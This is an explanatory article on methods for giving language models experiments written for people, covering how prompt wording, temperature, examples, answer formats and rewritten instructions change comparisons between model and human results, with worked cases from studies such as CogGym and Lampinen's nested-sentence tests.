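# Giving language models experiments written for people: how the prompt affects comparisons with human data

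## Why a human experiment cannot simply be pasted into a model

A language model is a computer program trained to continue text. Since about 2022, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have been giving these models experiments written for people (choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, logic puzzles, survey questions) and comparing their answers with human ones. Some researchers want to know how the model itself behaves. Others hope it can forecast what people would do, or replace some participants, since a model answers in seconds and costs very little.

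A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual prompt for simulating participants as having three parts: a description of a person or group, a text such as a short scenario (a "vignette"), and the questions. Human experiments do not come in this form, so somebody has to put an on-screen slider into words as a scale, decide whether the prompt for the twentieth question includes the previous nineteen, and specify the format of the answers. Any of these decisions can change the result, and the human data do not show which decision is right.

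### What a model receives and returns

A model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Each answer is therefore a sample, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

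A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the software draws that token with probability

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a prompt describes an unfair offer of money, and at *T* = 1 the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "reject" 0.3. About 70 of 100 samples will then accept. At *T* = 0.5 the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them, so about 84 accept. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, and all 100 accept. Nothing in the human experiment corresponds to this setting, and early studies picked opposite ends of it. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, chose 0, which gave them one fixed answer per question. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*,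 chose 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unmodified.

A researcher can also skip the sampling and read the token probabilities directly. Aher and colleagues did this wherever an experiment had a short list of permitted answers. For a prompt *s* and permitted answers *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, they took the probability of each answer and divided it by the total, *Z*:

*P*(*c*ᵢ) = *p*(*c*ᵢ | *s*) / *Z*, with *Z* = Σⱼ *p*(*c*ⱼ | *s*)

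The result equals the share of valid answers that infinitely many samples would give. *Z* is also useful because it measures how much of the model's probability falls on permitted answers. In one experiment, the smallest model reached only 51 per cent, so almost half of its output was not an answer to the question.

On some commercial models, researchers have lost control of temperature, access to token probabilities, or both. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's model now ignores. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an error message indicating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. According to a user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting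 when its reasoning is off. Without either control, a researcher can only sample repeatedly at the setting the company has chosen.

Chat models divide the text into a system prompt and turns that alternate between the user and the model. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, for example that the model is a participant in a study. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software must supply the earlier conversation again at each turn, and anything it leaves out cannot affect the answer. For experiments with many trials, Binz and Schulz supplied this memory themselves by adding each response and its feedback to the text before asking for the next choice.

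### What a participant gets

A person who joins an online study reads a consent page, knows what the study pays, and often works through instructions, practice trials and a short quiz before the first real question. The trials then appear on a screen, and the person remembers earlier ones to some degree, whether or not the researcher wants that.

The human and model versions of an experiment can differ even when both are built from the same specification. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe CogGym, a collection of experiments for comparing people with models, in *COGGYM*. They write each experiment as a single specification, from which software builds a web page for people and a prompt for models. In their worked example, people see a slider from 0 to 100 whose handle starts at 50, while the model gets a line of text giving the two ends of the scale, with no handle. The model's system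 prompt tells it that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment and must return only a JSON object, a format for exchanging data between programs. The template for that object also asks for a brief reason, which the slider does not collect.

Differences in the instructions and practice given to people and models can determine which of them does better. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) recounts a dispute over sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. Models had failed on these sentences, but they had been given only the sentences, while the human participants had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every response. When another researcher added example sentences to the prompt, the model he tested did better than the people.

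### Describing the model, or predicting people

Studies of this kind have two aims, which call for different prompts. One is to describe the model's own behaviour, using people for comparison. The other is to use the model to predict people's behaviour or replace human participants.

Aher and colleagues give two prompts that show the difference. Both concern garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but which readers misread at first ("The old man the boat"). The first prompt defines the term, gives two labelled examples and asks the model to classify a new sentence. The second tells a story in which a Ms. Olson judges whether the sentence is grammatical, and stops just before her answer. A good result for the first prompt is the correct label, but for the second it is that Ms. Olson wrongly calls the sentence ungrammatical about as often as people do.

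A prompt can therefore reveal what a model has learned without predicting how people would answer. Aher and colleagues had models simulate people estimating obscure quantities. With the most heavily trained models, most of the simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Those answers show that the models had learned the correct figure, but they are useless as a forecast of what members of the public would guess.

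CogGym handles this problem with two prompts. The standard prompt has the model answer as one participant, and the second asks it to estimate how a whole group of people would respond. Wu and colleagues scored both against the real distribution of human answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. On text experiments, the median score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.29 from ten repeated answers to the standard prompt and 0.11 from the explicit estimate. Repeated answers measure how much the model's own output varies, while the estimate measures what the model predicts about people, so Wu and colleagues do not treat the better score as a correction of the worse one. Someone studying how consistently Gemini assigns blame needs the repeated answers, even if they match human answers poorly.

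How a researcher may choose the wording also depends on the study's aim. According to Ivanova, a study of whether a model can do a task at all may reasonably search for the prompt on which the model performs best. A study of whether the model behaves like people should vary the wording systematically and compare how the same changes affect the model and people.

Replacing participants with a model needs even stronger justification. In the undated post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman objects to the common practice of showing that a model reproduces some human results and then trusting it on related questions. She argues that a model may be nearly right on average but more accurate for some kinds of participant than for others, and that even a small bias of this kind can distort the effect under study. She prefers to collect some human answers alongside the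 simulated ones and use the human answers to correct the estimate. In the few demonstrations with human-subject data so far, adding the model's answers helped at most about as much as recruiting 15 per cent more participants.

### The gap and the prompt artefact

Write *m*(*p*) for the model's mean response under prompt *p*, and *h* for the mean of the human baseline, the human responses that serve as the comparison. The observed gap is

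*g*(*p*) = *m*(*p*) − *h*

Papers often report this number as a fact about the model and leave out the *p*. But most experiments have several defensible prompts, meaning versions that a careful researcher could have chosen before seeing any results and that a critic would accept as fair. A gap is a prompt artefact if its sign or practical size depends on which of these prompts the researcher used.

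In an invented example, people rate how much a driver is to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean is 62, and the researcher has decided in advance that differences under 5 points do not matter. Three defensible prompts give model means of 75, 60 and 48, which differ from the human mean by +13, −2 and −14. A team using the first prompt would report that the model blames more harshly than people, a team using the second that it matches them, and a team using the third that it is more lenient. The match is as much an artefact of the prompt as the two differences, but researchers are least likely to recheck it. If the gaps had been +13, +9 and +16, the size of the difference would still be uncertain, but all three prompts would support the claim that the model is harsher. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of *m*(*p*) for a given prompt more precise but does not reduce the spread between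 prompts.

The definition applies to a particular claim, and a single study may make several. Many experiments are designed to measure the difference between two conditions. If a prompt raised every answer by ten points, the model's mean in each condition would be an artefact, but the difference between the conditions would not be, because it would stay the same.

An early study showed that the order of items in a prompt can change a model's answer. In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave the right answer, but chose A and K when they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K. Whether GPT-3 did better than most people on this task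 therefore depended on the order of the cards. Reversing the order of answer options can also flip a model's political self-identification.

The evidence from Schröder and colleagues is more worrying for agreement between models and people. They slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier work, and the similarity between human and model ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied from model to model. They changed the scenarios and not the instructions around them, so they were testing whether agreement carries over to new material. Still, anyone who used only the published wording would have overestimated how closely the models' ratings match people's.

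### From the first replications to the present

Results from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to current models, but most of the methods still in use go back to that work. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve classic vignettes. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given. They did not take this as evidence that the model reasons like a person, because small changes to the vignettes broke the pattern and because the vignettes are so famous that they were probably in its training data. So they turned to tasks that a program could generate from scratch, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. On these, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people.

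Aher and colleagues set out to simulate human participants. They gave each simulated participant a title and a surname, and had the model continue a record of that person's behaviour. For Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a stranger ever stronger electric shocks, the model wrote what the participant did at each of 30 levels. A second prompt classified the action as a shock or a refusal, and the program then added the experimenter's scripted reaction. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's original. Aher and colleagues knew that wording mattered, so for questions with fixed answers they revised their prompts until *Z* was close to 1 before looking at the outcomes. This prevents a researcher from picking the prompt that gives the desired result, but it cannot show that another equally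 clear prompt would have given the same result.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) follows the research from these simulations to later work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. In a similar study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in 2026, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects but systematically overestimated their size. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, found the success surprising and warned against confusing predicting responses with understanding people. Individuals are harder to predict than averages. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports a study in which "digital twins", models set up to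 imitate particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

CogGym tests 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments from 100 papers, running every trial ten times. Its main score is *R*², the squared correlation between a model's mean answers and the human means, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The best model scored 0.59 on text experiments, while comparing one half of the human data with the other gave a reference value of 0.93. To check whether faulty conversion or noisy data explained the gap, Wu and colleagues reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human means scored 0.84 against the original ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's means scored 0.62.

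That check covers the experiments and the human data but not the prompt, since every model received the same one. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained on human behavioural data, and its developers had presented it as able to "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". On CogGym's text experiments it scored 0.42, below the 0.48 of the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The extra training may not carry over to these experiments, or a prompt that ends in a request for JSON may suit Centaur badly. We can't tell which from results based on a single prompt.

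## What counts as the same conditions for people and models

To judge whether a prompt is defensible, a researcher needs a standard for what it should share with the human experiment. One standard is literal equivalence, where the model reads the same words as the participants. Another is functional equivalence, where the model gets the same help understanding and doing the task, even if that help takes a different form.

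It is easier to check whether models and people received literally the same instructions. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), one prompt used the exact instructions that people had read before rating sentences from 1 to 10. A follow-up study tested whether refined instructions would bring the models' ratings closer to the human ones. The new prompt told the models to stay within the scale and to justify each rating in a sentence, which people did not have to do.

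The two standards can conflict. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) tested whether Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, could choose the right verb in complicated sentences. An instruction like those in human studies, which announced a study on language comprehension and asked for careful, grammatical completions, hardly changed the error rate. An introduction that falsely presented the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky helped more. Two ordinary example sentences, with no instruction, helped far more than either.

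Chinchilla was trained only to continue text, and Lampinen expects instructions to work better on models trained to follow them. So what makes conditions functionally equivalent for people and a model depends on the model. The example sentences that Chinchilla needed may be unnecessary for a current chat model.

### The nested-sentence experiments

The dispute over verb agreement that Ivanova recounts concerned sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous". The verb "interrupts" has to agree with "boy", even though the plural "daughters" comes right before it and the plural "actors" opens the sentence. Linguists call the sentence nested because one subject and its verb ("boy" and "interrupts") come between another subject and its verb ("actors" and "are"). Researchers label each version by whether its three nouns are singular or plural. Models do worst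 on this version, which is labeled PSP for plural, singular, plural.

The human data come from Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They tested 61 Italian psychology students in two sessions of 270 trials each. The students read sentences one word at a time and had to spot errors. Each session began with 40 practice trials. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, the students did barely better than chance (p = 0.028), and a small neural network trained on Italian Wikipedia did worse than chance.

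Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, then tested eight transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, including four sizes of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They provided only the start of each sentence and checked whether the models gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The English models were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb, but fell below chance on PSP sentences when three words such as "near the cabinet" came between them. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' handling of syntax is brittle compared with people's.

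Lampinen ran the same English test on two versions of Chinchilla, with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Before each test item he placed two or eight correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." He wrote three prompts of each length. He also reanalysed the students' data to see how they did when they first met each kind of error after practice. The table gives error rates on the inner verb of PSP sentences, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

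| Tested | Help | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | None | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Two example sentences | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Eight example sentences | 15.8% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Two example sentences | 24.6% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Eight example sentences | 21.6% |
| Students, first encounter | Instructions, practice and feedback | 53.7% |

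Two sentences of text were enough to change whether the model or people did better. The large model even coped with an extra level of nesting, which nobody had tried on the students. With eight examples, it made errors 38.7 per cent of the time.

The human figure of 53.7 per cent is much less certain, with a margin of roughly 13 points either way, because only 55 students completed the experiment. The students seemed to make fewer mistakes as they saw more PSP sentences, but each saw only five with an error in the inner verb, and the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063). People may start at chance and learn the task during the experiment, but these data can't establish that.

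### The argument for giving models the same help

The case for matching the help can be set out in steps:

1. A score depends on ability, but also on whether the person or model has grasped the task and is set to answer correctly.
2. Instructions, practice and feedback gave the students that understanding.
3. A bare sentence does not do the same for a model. Models learn from all kinds of text, including careless forum posts and deliberately bad grammar, so a wrong verb can be a reasonable prediction of what comes next.
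4. A gap between people who had help and a model that had none can therefore appear even if their abilities are equal.
5. Anyone who attributes the gap to ability must first give the model help that does the same job, or show that such help makes no difference.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, and Lampinen has some direct evidence for it. He searched Chinchilla's training text for the pattern of the nested sentences and found 181 matches. Of the 50 he read, 43 were really nested, and at least seven of those contained grammatical errors. The conclusion applies only to claims about ability, so someone describing how Chinchilla continues a sentence without a prompt can still report the 91.8 per cent.

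One objection is that the examples may teach the model the answer. The experiment would then measure how quickly the model learns from a prompt rather than what it already knew. To guard against this, Lampinen used examples that shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences and never came from the hardest version. In a further experiment, he used eight examples with no nesting, such as "The dogs eat meat by the bushes", and Chinchilla still made far fewer errors on PSP sentences than people did.

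The error pattern is also evidence against simple copying. In the two-sentence prompt that Lampinen gives as typical, each inner verb agrees with the noun right before it. A model that copied this rule would get PSP sentences wrong. The inner verb in the prompt also differs in number from the first noun each time, and a model that copied this pattern would fail whenever all three nouns were plural. Chinchilla made no errors on those sentences.

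However, examples do more than show the model what the task is. Errors fell somewhat as Lampinen swapped more nested sentences into the prompt, and rose when he shuffled the examples so that one pattern of singular and plural nouns dominated. With only one nested sentence in the prompt, the error rate was close to that of people, so the claim that Chinchilla beats people depends partly on the choice of examples. The claim that it can handle these sentences at all is much safer. The students' practice could also have taught them something, since it was far longer than any of the prompts.

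Another objection is that people have used language for decades and taken many tests, so matching what happens during one session leaves most of the difference between people and models in place. This is true, but it doesn't justify withholding the examples. A student who hears "this is an experiment" already knows that the researcher wants correct answers, so the instruction only has to bring that knowledge to mind. A model may need different text to produce the same effect.

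Models have usually seen more language than people have. Even the small Italian network was trained on about 80 million tokens, while Lakretz and colleagues put the language a child hears in its first three years at under 30 million. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could learn nested sentences from a human amount of text. His results therefore provide evidence about what Chinchilla can do after training, but little about whether it learns as efficiently as a child. There is also no way to convert years of schooling into a number of example sentences. The practical answer is to test several amounts of help and report all the results, as Lampinen did.

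Lampinen describes follow-up work by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) on whether models correctly apply a category's properties to its members. Examples improved the answers, but the benefit varied between models and depended on whether a simpler rule of thumb would give the wrong answer. Even with examples, the models remained less robust than people.

### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot keep all of it in mind. They use the term "task demands" for what a test requires beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) use arithmetic as an example in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes the task demands.

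Hu and Frank tested whether these demands hurt weaker models more. They used 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. In each of four domains, they compared a high-demand version of a task with a low-demand one. For the low-demand version, they often measured token probabilities instead of asking the model a question.

| Domain and task | High-demand version | Low-demand version | Did the gap shrink with model size? |
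|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning: solve a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Word prediction: supply the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then read the probability of the right word | Read that probability straight after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
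| Grammaticality: find the grammatical sentence in a pair | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Models generally did better on the low-demand versions, and the difference was usually greatest for the smallest models. In the Pythia family, however, the gap stayed roughly constant across sizes in three of the four domains, perhaps because those models had trained on much less text. On the reflective puzzles, larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so they scored no better than smaller ones even on the low-demand version. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction throughout its training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the low-demand versions.

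Guessing may explain part of the result in the two reasoning domains. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided, so weak models would show a large gap even if the list revealed no hidden ability. The grammaticality test avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50 per cent in both versions, but it has the weakest statistical evidence of the three significant results. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each of the questions about words and grammar, and another wording might have produced a different gap.

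All these models date from early 2024 or before, and later results are more mixed. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reports work by Jang and colleagues, who compared human ratings of how acceptable sentences sound with the ratings of newer models. When asked directly for a rating, three of the models matched people closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. The token probabilities of the openly available models matched people less well, at 0.72 to 0.79, so asking directly did not put these three models at a disadvantage. A fourth model, LLaVA-1.5, reached only 0.39 when asked, although its token probabilities did about as well as the others'. Lappin attributes this to the model not being trained to follow prompts.

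LLaVA-1.5 and one of the successful models, Qwen2.5, both have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with people, not accuracy, so their study does not directly repeat Hu and Frank's. But it suggests that a method that places low demands on one model can be the worse choice for another, and that researchers should check this on the model they are studying.

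### Stating where the conditions differ

One of Ivanova's ten guidelines for cognitive tests of language models covers matching the conditions for people and models. If people need instructions to do well, the model should get them too. If people do well without practice, a model must also do well without examples for its performance to count as human-level. Researchers may use different conditions for theoretical or practical reasons, but they must justify the difference and point it out when they present the results.

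*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) follows this rule when choosing an answer format. The researchers asked for one-word answers and explained that models had done better with these than with free-length answers on an earlier version of the test. Readers can therefore see that the format probably helps the models, so if a model still does worse than people, the format is unlikely to be the reason.

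Researchers can match conditions by letting the model learn during the experiment or by limiting how much people can learn. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) kept earlier trials and their feedback in the prompt, as Binz and Schulz had done, so the model could learn during the session much as a participant would. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each participant two practice items and then a single test sentence, so participants couldn't learn from earlier test sentences. This design needs many more participants, but it suits a comparison with a model that sees each item in a fresh conversation.

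Another of Ivanova's guidelines is to test people with the same items and instructions as the model. She criticises a 2023 study by Kosinski for crediting a GPT-3.5 model with a nine-year-old's ability to work out what others believe when no children or adults had taken the new test. The study also lacked control stories in which the character's belief was true. When Kosinski added them, the model's score fell from 90 to 35 per cent. Giving people the same test would not have exposed that weakness, so Ivanova also recommends using control conditions and checking for shortcuts to the right answer.

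Lampinen's own comparison still tested people and models under different conditions, and he lists the differences. The students read Italian, while the models read English. The students looked for errors and could respond up to the end of the sentence, while the models had to choose a verb at once. The error rates also measure slightly different things, because a student who called every sentence incorrect would never miss an error, but no such habit would help a model choose between two verbs. These differences cannot explain why Chinchilla's errors fell from 92 to 19 per cent, since they were the same with and without the examples, but they do weaken the claim that Chinchilla outperforms people.

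## How instructions for people are rewritten as prompts

Rewriting an instruction sheet as a prompt takes many small edits. Some are necessary because a model cannot circle a number or take home cash. Others are for convenience, usually so that a program can read the answers. An edit is substantive if it changes what the respondent knows, has to do or stands to gain. Some edits fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, researchers cannot pay a model, but they make a substantive choice when they decide what to write in place of the promise of pay.

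### An allocation game, line by line

In an allocation game, one person divides a sum of money between themselves and a stranger. The table shows how an invented instruction sheet for such a game is rewritten as a prompt. The middle column, read from top to bottom, is the finished prompt.

| Sheet for people | Prompt for the model | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing) | You are a participant in an economics experiment. | Substantive: adds a role |
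| READ BOTH PAGES BEFORE YOU START. | Read all the instructions before you answer. | Forced: a prompt has no pages |
| You are Person A. Person B is in another room, and you will never meet. | You are Person A. Person B is in another room, and you will never meet. | None |
| You have ten £1 coins. When you leave, we will pay you for each coin you keep. | You have ten £1 coins. Imagine that we will pay you for each coin you keep. | Substantive: real pay becomes imaginary |
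| You can give Person B as many coins as you like. Person B has to accept. | You can give Person B as many coins as you like. Person B has to accept. | None |
| Try a practice round. An assistant will check your sums. | For example, if you give 2 coins, you keep 8. | Substantive: an example replaces practice and feedback |
| If you gave 6 coins, how many would you keep? Show the assistant your answer. | (Deleted) | Convenience: the researcher could have kept the question |
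| You have one minute. | (Deleted) | Forced: a prompt can mention a time limit but not impose it |
| Circle the coins you want to give. (Picture of ten coins in two rows of five) | How many coins do you give to Person B? | Forced: a text answer cannot circle anything |
| (Nothing) | Reply with a whole number from 0 to 10 and nothing else. | Convenience: a program can read the answer |
| Afterwards, we will explain what the study was about. | (Deleted) | Convenience: nothing follows the answer |

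The last column gives the reason for each edit but doesn't show its effect. The picture has to be removed, but its two rows of five coins suggest an even split, and replacing it with a question removes that suggestion. The worked example may lower the amount the model gives, because it mentions only a small gift. Adding a second example with a gift of 8 would balance it. Even an unedited line can change its meaning. For the student in the laboratory, Person B and the money are real, but the model has no Person B unless the researcher runs a second session to play the part.

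### Layout, pictures and time

CogGym, Wu and colleagues' software, makes most of these edits automatically. It strips the web formatting from the instructions, including bold type and the breaks between screens, and puts any instruction images inside the prompt. It then adds the material and questions for one trial. The model has all the instructions available when it answers, whereas a person may be unable to go back to an earlier screen.

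Before a study joins the collection, AI agents compare the converted version with the original on ten points, including the order of trials, the response scales, practice and timing. Researchers then review the converted version, and Wu and colleagues also asked the original authors for reviews. Reviewers are asked three questions, including whether a change in presentation could affect how participants behave. That question is about the version for people, but it would be just as useful for each line of a prompt.

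Plain text can also make a familiar layout confusing. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents software for giving psychological questionnaires to models. One of the questionnaires uses five-point scales that label only points 1, 3 and 5. In the prompt, this becomes "1. never or seldom, 2., 3. sometimes, 4., 5. very often". On a printed line, the blank points are clearly steps between the labels, but in a list they look like options with missing text. Another questionnaire's instructions mention a scoring scale at the end, but each prompt contains a single question and no scale.

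Describing a picture or video in words can do some of the interpreting that participants had to do themselves. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which people watched 16 videos of a robot and rated what it should do next, such as apologise or ask for help. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings when it read a short description of each video. The correlation was 0.57 when a version of GPT-4 that accepts images was given frames from the videos and a transcript of the dialogue.

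The descriptions came from the original paper, so their writers knew what each video was meant to show. One description mentions "unnecessary and slow movements". When given frames from videos like this, the model identified that the robot had succeeded but not that it had been inefficient. The 0.82 therefore measures how well GPT-4 judges a situation that a researcher has already interpreted, while the participants had to interpret the video themselves.

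Newer models still misread some pictures. In one CogGym experiment, a drawing shows pirates passing close to a map without picking it up and going straight to the place where they dig. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated their knowledge at 82 out of 100. GPT-5.2 averaged 36, and one of its explanations was that the pirates had made a detour to fetch the map. Adding a sentence that says they left the map behind would probably raise the model's rating, but the experiment would no longer test whether the model can see this in the drawing.

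Time limits are hard to translate into a prompt. A researcher can tell the model that people had three minutes to read a passage, but this doesn't put the model under the same constraint, because the passage stays available to it unless the researcher removes it.

### The answer instruction and the output format

Some questionnaires ask people to circle an answer, an instruction that Schelb and colleagues rewrite for models in R.U.Psycho. To test how much further the rewriting should go, they compared three prompt styles. The "natural" style resembled the instructions for a human respondent, the second added guidance for language models on choosing from a list, and the third also required the answer as a JSON object. Five models each completed 500 runs of an 11-item questionnaire on whether people focus on gains or on avoiding losses.

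| Instruction style | Refusals and apologies | Responses matching no answer option |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.07% | 1.99% |
| With guidance for models | 0.01% | 1.53% |
| With guidance and JSON | 0.00% | 1.17% |

These figures come from simple matching rules. A trained classifier put the last column at 2.37, 1.96 and 1.16 per cent, which gives the same ranking. Schelb and colleagues adopted the JSON style for their experiments. But the natural style already gave usable answers about 98 per cent of the time, and the comparison covers only how many answers were usable, not whether the average scores stayed the same. Gaining one usable answer in a hundred would not be worthwhile if the format also shifted the other answers.

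The JSON style also did not guarantee a usable answer. When the same template presented versions of the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can save five people by killing one, over half the responses from Zephyr 7B and the two smallest SmolLM models were unusable. GPT-4o and both Llama 3.1 models gave no unusable responses. Researchers who drop unusable answers should therefore report the share dropped for each model, because the remaining answers may not be representative.

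In the final template, the model must "choose the option that is closest to being correct" if none of the options are correct. A personality questionnaire has no correct answers, so this wording could encourage the model to treat it as a test. The instruction also doesn't allow the model to leave a question blank, which a person can do on a paper form.

### Pay, practice, comprehension questions and debriefing

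Much of what surrounds a human experiment never reaches the model. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), 195 people played two games of ten rounds each against GPT-4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players score only when they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

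Akata and colleagues gave people instructions with screenshots and required them to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before they could play. Participants had 20 seconds for each choice, and the researchers excluded 21 who ran out of time. GPT-4 received the same rules and history of earlier rounds as text. Participants earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their points, while GPT-4's points earned nothing.

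Akata and colleagues checked whether the name of the reward mattered to GPT-4. In games against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, they described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and also varied the order and labels of the choices. GPT-4 almost never cooperated after the defection, and joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. In the Battle of the Sexes, no combination changed GPT-4's behaviour. The name of the reward usually made little difference to this 2023 model, but none of the prompts promised it pay, so the check cannot show what such a promise would do.

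A researcher can delete the line about payment, turn the money into points, ask the model to imagine being paid, or keep the original promise. Keeping the promise preserves the wording but makes it false. The model may also comment that it has no use for money, and a strict output format would hide that comment. For a study that describes the model, imaginary pay or points are easier to defend, if the report makes clear that only the people had something to lose. A prompt that asks the model to predict the participants' choices should say that they received real money, because this is a fact about the people being predicted.

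Dropping the comprehension quiz causes a less obvious problem. In the repeated-games study, people had to pass the quiz to play, so all the human players had shown that they understood the rules, while a model that skips the quiz has not. Debriefing is the safest part to leave out because it follows the last answer, so it matters only if the same conversation continues to another task. Akata and colleagues told participants that their opponent might be human, then explained afterwards that it never was. A model given this explanation before a second game might be less likely to play as if its next opponent could be human.

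### Role sentences and the memory study

Role sentences that look similar can give the model different tasks. CogGym tells the model that it is a participant in an experiment, and Wachowiak and colleagues used nearly the same sentence. Neither sentence specifies that the participant is human, so the model can answer as itself. Other role sentences instruct the model to imitate a person.

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, tested what a request for imitation achieves. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and to nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two of Meta's Llama models and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The people did the tasks in random order, in one session of up to an hour, for a flat $20. Each model did every task 50 times with each of three prompts:

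- The task prompt described the task and did not mention people.
- The human prompt began "You are simulating a human participant in a psychology experiment." It then described what "the human" would see and do, including any time limit and the fact that the material would disappear.
- The memory prompt added two sentences to the human prompt. They asked the model to behave as much like a realistic human as possible, and reminded it that people have limited memory and make mistakes.

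Wang and colleagues say that the human prompt closely mirrors the instructions people read, but on some tasks the task prompt is closer. For the digit task, the task prompt addresses the model as "you", as the original addressed the participant, and repeats most of the original wording. The human prompt changes "you" to "the human" and adds that the digits will disappear. A difference in results between these two prompts could therefore come from the role sentence, the switch to the third person or the extra information. A difference between the human prompt and the memory prompt is easier to interpret, since the memory prompt only adds two sentences.

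Practice also changed in the "n-back" task, where participants judge whether a letter matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. People began with a short practice block and feedback, whereas the prompts gave a row of five letters with the right responses. This example shows the answer format, but it cannot correct a misunderstanding as feedback can.

The table gives mean scores for people and two of the models. GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed with the prompt, while those of the Qwen3-30B version that reasons before answering changed most with the memory prompt.

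| Task and score | People | GPT-5.4: task prompt | GPT-5.4: human prompt | GPT-5.4: memory prompt | Qwen3-30B: task prompt | Qwen3-30B: human prompt | Qwen3-30B: memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits (longest list, up to 20) | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 4.3 |
| Repeat digits backwards (longest list, up to 20) | 5.9 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 | 20 | 20 | 18.6 |
| N-back (share correct) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
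| Spot repeated words (correct answers before the third error) | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 55.8 |
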